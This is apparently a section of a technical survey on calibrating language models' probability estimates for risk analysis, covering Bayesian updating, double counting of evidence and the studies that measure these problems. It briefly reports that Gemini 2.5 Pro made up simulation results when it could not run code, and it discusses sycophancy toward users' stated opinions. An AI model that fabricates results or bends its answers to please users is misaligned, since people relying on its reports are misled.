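*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major models released since GPT-4 and found calibration results in none of them. Analysts therefore have to measure each version's calibration themselves. Versions can differ considerably, as when average confidence jumped between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

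Newer versions aren't always better, either. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three Llama versions with human survey data. The two older models matched the sign of the survey result for 13 of 14 pairs, and the newest matched it for only 10. The sample is too small to rank the models, but the result gives no reason to trust an update without testing it.

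*Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that after further training, the coverage of a model's conformal sets can collapse before its accuracy falls, so checking accuracy alone is not enough. It recommends keeping some test cases for each task and refitting after every update. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises running a fixed set of test items whenever the provider, version or settings change.

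With a fixed set of questions, the training data of a later version of the model may include the answers, and its confidence will then look better justified than it is. The analyst therefore needs to keep adding newer questions.

### Questions that never resolve

Hobor and colleagues split each of their four data sets at random, which satisfied the exchangeability assumption behind conformal prediction. Their good results after correction therefore don't show how well the correction would work on a fifth data set. A correction can still work when that assumption fails. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested its method on languages it hadn't used for fitting and got an average Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for token probabilities. However, measuring that success required correct answers to the new questions.

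For a target that never resolves, such as the annual chance that a certain dam fails, the analyst has to fit the correction on proxy questions. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee good calibration here. Suppose all the new questions look the same to the analyst, and the claims are true 25% of the time in one possible world and 75% in another. The analyst sees the same data in both worlds, so has to give the same probability, which must be at least 25 points off in one of them. Only an assumption about how the proxies relate to the target can rule out one of the worlds.

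When outcomes are missing, the analyst can instead use someone's judgement of how likely each answer is to be right. Dey and colleagues show that errors in that judgement do no harm if they average out among answers with the same stated confidence, but that a constant bias stays in the correction however many questions the analyst adds. If experts rate every answer 10 percentage points too likely to be right, a correction fitted to their ratings will also be 10 points too high.

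The analyst can at least measure how much the choice of proxies matters by fitting a separate correction for each of several kinds. Suppose repair times, inspection results and failures of similar equipment give slopes of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. A stated 95% then becomes 81%, 85% or 93%. That range describes the analyst's knowledge better than any single number does, so it would be sensible to carry the range into the prior.

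### An experiment that would settle it

The missing quantity is how much the right correction varies from topic to topic, which is τ in the pooling formula. To measure it, researchers could collect about 200 new questions in each of 20 topics and ask several models for probabilities before the answers exist, which rules out leakage. They would then leave out one topic at a time, fit the corrections on the other 19, and count how often each correction beat both the stated probabilities and a constant forecast on the omitted topic. With 200 questions near 80%, each topic's rate would have a standard error of about 3 points, and 20 topics would be enough to estimate τ to within roughly 16%.

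Anyone with the data from Dai and colleagues could run a simpler version of this experiment now. Their 11,355 original questions are sorted into ten categories, and each category could be held out in turn to test a correction learned on the other nine. If the right correction varied by only 3 points between topics, analysts could apply one learned on other topics with little risk, but if it varied by 15, such a correction would be little better than a guess. The full experiment should also include topics closer to risk analysis, such as component failures and the success rates of simulated cyberattacks, because results from politics and finance may be a poor guide to either.

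## Does correcting the inputs make the posterior right?

Suppose a correction holds on new questions, so that 75% of the events with a corrected probability of 75% happen. An analyst who uses that 75% as the prior in Bayes' rule can still get a badly wrong posterior, because the likelihood ratio also has to be right and the evidence has to be new.

### When a calibrated prior gives a calibrated posterior

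Let r be the corrected prior for a claim and E the new evidence. If the prior is calibrated, a share r of all the claims with that prior are true. Applying Bayes' rule within this group gives

posterior odds = r/(1 − r) × P(E | true, r) / P(E | false, r).

The analyst rarely knows that last ratio, but usually knows P(E | true) / P(E | false), for example from the published error rates of a medical test. The two ratios are equal if the evidence is independent of the model's report given the truth. This means the evidence turns up equally often among true claims whatever confidence the model stated, and likewise among false claims. In that case, the posterior is the actual share of true claims among those with this prior and this evidence, so it is calibrated.

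A blood test nearly meets the condition if the model saw only the patient's symptoms. Even then the condition can fail, because advanced disease may cause both obvious symptoms and a stronger test result.

### Evidence that the model has already used

The condition fails most clearly when the model has already seen the evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and a favourable opinion poll has a likelihood ratio of 4. A model that has read the poll, and knows nothing else, correctly states 80%. An analyst who then updates on the same poll gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The right likelihood ratio for this second update is 1, because every claim the model put at 80% had a favourable poll, whether or not the claim was true. With an unfavourable poll, the same mistake turns a correct 20% into 6%.

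No test of the prior can reveal this problem, because the 80% was right. It shows up only when we compare the posteriors with outcomes and find that events given a 94% probability happen 80% of the time.

An analyst can avoid double counting by asking for the prior before the evidence exists, or by keeping it out of the model's search results. If it is too late for that, tempering can reduce the damage:

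posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + α × log likelihood ratio

Setting α to 1 treats the evidence as entirely new, and setting it to 0 ignores the evidence. With an α of 0.5, the poll's ratio of 4 counts as 2. The analyst can estimate α from resolved cases, but a single value is an average, so it gives too little weight to evidence the model hadn't seen and too much to evidence it had.

### Ten steps at 80%

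Risk models often multiply several probabilities, and the errors multiply too. If an attack needs ten independent steps and each works 80% of the time, the attack succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the analyst puts each step at 90%, the estimate is 35%, more than three times the true value.

Correction helps a lot here, but the remaining error still grows over the ten steps. If every step is 2 percentage points too high after correction, the final probability is 28% too high. Random errors of that size would partly cancel and typically change the result by only about 8%. But an analyst who uses one recalibration map for all ten steps will probably make errors in the same direction.

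Correcting each step also does nothing about dependence between steps. Suppose half of the targets are poorly defended, so that each step works 95% of the time, and the other half are well defended, so that each works 65% of the time. Every step has an overall success rate of 80%, so 80% is perfectly calibrated. But the attack succeeds against

0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰ = 31%

of targets, not 11%. This matters for any model that estimates steps separately and then combines them, as Murray and colleagues do for cyberattacks.

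The analyst can solve the problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. In this example, the chance is 80% for the first step, 83% for the second and 94% for the tenth, because an attacker who has got that far is probably facing a weak target. Multiplying the chances for all the steps gives exactly 31%. These conditional chances are harder to calibrate, though, because only about a third of attempts reach the tenth step.

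### BASIL: correcting, then updating

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, corrected models' priors and then compared two ways of updating them. Their main subject was sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. They asked models, from a one-billion-parameter Llama to Claude Haiku 4.5, how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was socially acceptable. For each claim, a model stated a prior, the probability of some evidence if the claim was true and if it was false, and a posterior given the evidence. The method then has four steps:

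1. Fit isotonic regression to the stated priors, using the known answers.
2. Multiply the odds of each stated posterior by the factor by which the correction changed the odds of its prior.
3. Put the corrected prior and the model's stated likelihoods into Bayes' rule to get a second posterior.
4. Measure the gap between the two posteriors.

The first step improved the priors' Brier score from 0.267 to 0.189 when each model answered five times. Correcting the priors without rescaling the stated posteriors widened the gap between the two posteriors, but doing both narrowed it significantly.

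Correcting only the prior can widen the gap between the posterior a model states and the one Bayes' rule gives, but this isn't a problem for an analyst who updates by formula. Suppose a model states a prior of 50%, likelihoods with a ratio of 4, and a posterior of 60%. Bayes' rule gives 80%, so the gap is 20 points. If the correction lowers the prior to 5%, Bayes' rule gives 17%, and the gap grows to 43 points because the stated posterior still reflects the old prior. The 17% is correct if the likelihoods are right.

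Rescaling the stated posterior turns 60% into 7% and reduces the gap to 10 points. But the odds of the two posteriors still differ by a factor of 2.7, as they did before, because the second and third steps multiply both odds by the same number. The gap in percentage points shrinks only because both posteriors are now close to zero. Correction does help with priors of exactly 0 or 1, which no evidence can move. After correction, the share of formula posteriors stuck at 0 or 1 fell from 16.7% to 4.9%.

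Correction barely changed the effect of the user's opinion either. When the prompt stated that the user believed the claim, GPT-4o-mini's log-odds rose by 0.398 before correction and 0.402 after, so the opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.5 in both cases. For the smallest Llama model, the factor was about 3.2. An analyst who mentions an opinion to the model and then combines the model's answer with that opinion counts it twice.

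Atwell and colleagues don't compare the posteriors with outcomes. They couldn't do so for the conversations, because the evidence was a hypothetical event written by another model, and a conversation's real ending doesn't show what would have happened after that event. But the social norms data set records whether each behaviour is acceptable in the country given as evidence, so they or anyone else with those answers could test whether corrected priors lead to better posteriors.

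### Agents that update on one another's reports

When several models discuss a question, each one's report becomes evidence for the next. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study what happens if the reports are distorted in two ways at once:

report = 50% + c × (own probability − 50%) + λ × (previous report − 50%)

Here c represents how much the agent overstates or understates its confidence, and λ represents how far its report shifts towards the previous speaker's. Something like this shift appeared in Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, where a simulated expert abandoned a good estimate after seeing the others' answers.

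If λ is zero, ordinary recalibration is enough in principle, because each report corresponds to one underlying probability. With a pull, the same report can correspond to different probabilities. Suppose c is 1 and λ is 0.5. An agent reports 70% if its own probability is 60% and the previous report was 70%, or if its own probability is 80% and the previous report was 30%. If the two cases are equally common, 70% of the claims reported at 70% are true, so ordinary recalibration would change nothing. But a listener who has also heard the previous report should believe 60% in the first case and 80% in the second.

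Cross-calibration is the stricter requirement that a report stay calibrated among cases with the same previous report. The analyst achieves it by fitting a map that takes both reports as inputs. Shi and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, such a map recovers the agent's own probability exactly for any λ if the previous report was correct. Cross-calibration is another form of the condition for a calibrated posterior, since the map captures what a report implies given the other evidence.

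They tested the idea on small mazes in which each of two agents saw half of the cells. They deliberately distorted the reports of small models trained for the task. When they distorted only the confidence, ordinary recalibration recovered much of the lost performance, though small errors in the correction accumulated from round to round. When they added the pull, the map with both inputs recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

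The results with commercial models are less clear. For three of the four, stating probabilities worked no better than naming the next move. A map with both inputs, fitted on 100 mazes, at least doubled the average success rate on 30 others. But the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right. It did about as well as the map for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5. Much of the gain therefore came from the base rate, which an ordinary map could also have learned.

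### Updating by formula or by the model

An analyst can apply Bayes' rule, or give the model the evidence and ask for a posterior. Which is better depends mostly on where the likelihoods come from.

Current models can calculate the posterior if the prompt supplies the inputs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented eight classes of protein and six experiments, and gave models the prior and all the probabilities needed to identify a protein from its results. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true class was over 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent, and the remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

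In a harder version, no formula gives the likelihoods, so they have to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method, but made up the results when it had no way to run code. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact agent. Analysts can therefore leave the calculation to a capable model that can run code, though they should check that the code ran.

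Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating passing one threshold and then a higher one. In almost every test, more than half of the sets of answers were contradictory when they asked in separate chats. The share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma when they asked in a single chat. Priors and likelihoods elicited in separate chats may therefore be inconsistent, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

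Real evidence rarely comes with likelihoods attached. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, by Kevin Murphy, tests both approaches on 80 questions using the same search results. Murphy's agent normally keeps a running probability with a written summary of the evidence for and against, and revises both after each search. In the alternative version, Gemini 3 Flash rates from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it weren't. The logarithm of

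(first rating + 0.5) / (second rating + 0.5)

then serves as the log likelihood ratio, and a tempered Bayes' rule adds up the evidence from all the searches. Murphy reports a rescaled Brier score, which the table converts back:

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability, no update | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Bayes' rule with elicited ratings, best version | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| The agent's own update | 0.088 | 0.083 |

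The formula achieved less than half of the agent's improvement, even though Murphy chose the α that worked best on the same questions. That α was 0.35, which shrinks a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1.6. In the simplest version, where the ratings ignored earlier searches, the best α was 0.05, so the evidence had almost no effect. Asking for the likelihood ratio directly worked even worse, because the answers were inflated and often in the wrong direction.

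Double counting probably explains part of this. Successive searches find overlapping reports, and for questions from prediction markets, the starting probability was the market price, which already reflects much of the news. The choice of model may also matter, since the agent's main results use the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. But nothing in the test suggests that Bayes' rule is at fault. A typicality rating is only a rough substitute for a likelihood, and the formula doesn't correct errors in the ratings.

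The likelihoods a model states can be so inaccurate that correcting its prior makes no difference. In one experiment repeated in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability if the claim was false. An infinite ratio makes the posterior 100% whether the prior is an uncorrected 90% or a corrected 10%.

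When a language model does the updating itself, it makes errors that a formula avoids. Bayes' rule gives the same answer regardless of the order of the evidence, if the likelihoods stay the same. But in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models' probabilities of conviction depended on that order, even when the prompt told them to update by Bayes' rule.

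Larger models seem to update better, but not always by the right amount. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models' updates correlate more strongly with the ones Bayes' rule requires. However, a model whose updates were all twice the correct size would still have a perfect correlation. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that larger models can overreact to coin tosses, moving to extreme probabilities when the correct ones are still moderate.

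Training can improve a model's updates, and the choice of training target matters here too. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend one of three flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. A version trained to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant matched that assistant's recommendations 84% of the time. A version trained on the flights the user preferred matched them 69% of the time, and the untrained model was close to the 33% expected by chance. The user's next choice often can't be inferred from a few earlier ones, so it is probably a noisier training target than the ideal assistant's best guess.

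### Before and after a medical test

In medicine, researchers can check both inputs directly because they can estimate the right probability before and after a test. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on five cases that 553 clinicians had already answered. In the pneumonia case, GPT-4's median probability was 72% before the test, 95% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one. The reference ranges were 25–42%, 46–65% and 10–19%.

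GPT-4's prior was too high, and it also overreacted to the test. Its medians imply a likelihood ratio of 7.4 for a positive result and 0.13 for a negative one, while the reference ranges imply about 2.6 and 0.33. The table shows what happens if an analyst corrects the prior to 34%, corrects the likelihood ratios, or corrects both:

| Correction | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|
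| None | 95% | 25% |
| Prior only | 79% | 6% |
| Likelihood ratios only | 87% | 46% |
| Both | 57% | 15% |
| Reference range | 46–65% | 10–19% |

Correcting only the prior leaves the posterior too high after a positive test and makes it too low after a negative one. GPT-4's errors in the prior and the likelihood ratio partly cancelled after a negative test, so correcting only the likelihood ratio makes that posterior much worse.

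In the case about reduced blood flow to the heart, GPT-4's prior needed no correction. It was 3%, within the reference range of 1–4%. But after a positive stress test, GPT-4 gave a probability of 69%, when the right answer was 2–11%. Those two estimates imply a likelihood ratio of about 72, whereas the correct ratio is between 2 and 3.

That case also shows a way to check probabilities without knowing the outcomes. The prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each test result is, so it must lie between them. GPT-4's median estimate was 3% before the stress test and 5% after a negative result. It also rose after a positive result, and under Bayes' rule both results can't raise the probability.

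The clinicians had some of the same problems. Their median estimate for heart disease rose from 10% to 70% after the positive stress test. Before testing and after negative results, GPT-4's average errors were smaller than the clinicians', but after positive results it had no consistent advantage. In the fifth case, which supplied all the figures needed, GPT-4 correctly gave 2% and the median clinician gave 95%. So even this early model could apply Bayes' rule to stated numbers, and its main weakness was judging how much a real test result should change the probability.

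How well people update also depends on the form of the information. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* cites a study in which clinicians updated correctly 8% of the time when given a test's error rates, 34% when given its likelihood ratio and 73% when given a graph.

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the same cases to a later model, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Its estimates were similar to GPT-4's, except that they were closer to the reference range for the stress test. The best models are now well ahead of both, so their errors may be smaller.

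### Where to put the correction

If an analyst has enough past cases with a stated prior, the same kind of evidence and a known outcome, the best place for the correction is at the end. A single map can then correct both inputs:

corrected log-odds = a × prior log-odds + b × log likelihood ratio + c

Here a and c apply Platt scaling to the model's stated prior. A b below 1 means that the likelihood ratios are too extreme or that the model had already used some of the evidence in its prior. Separate slopes matter because a model can be underconfident in its priors and still overweight evidence, and a map that used only the final answer could not separate these two errors. But complete cases are scarcer than resolved questions, and the map may not hold for a different kind of evidence.

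With few complete cases, it makes more sense to correct each input against its own record. A recalibration map can correct the model's prior, and the likelihood ratio should come from measured error rates where they exist. Where they don't, Murphy's results favour letting the model do the update and then correcting its final answer.

The posterior needs its own test in either case, because inputs that each pass their own tests can still combine into a wrong posterior. In the attack example, a perfect record on each of the ten steps would not show whether the whole attack succeeds 11% or 31% of the time. Fifty complete attempts probably would, since about 5 would succeed at the first rate and about 15 at the second. The analyst should also score posteriors separately for evidence that supported the claim and evidence that counted against it. When only the prior was corrected, the pneumonia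 estimates were too high in one group and too low in the other, and an overall average could have hidden both errors.

For an event that will never resolve, such as the failure of a particular dam, the analyst can still test the same procedure on an earlier event in the chain leading to it. For example, the model might state the probability that a dam's next inspection will find a leak. The analyst could update that probability on new sensor readings, then compare the posteriors for many dams with what inspectors find.
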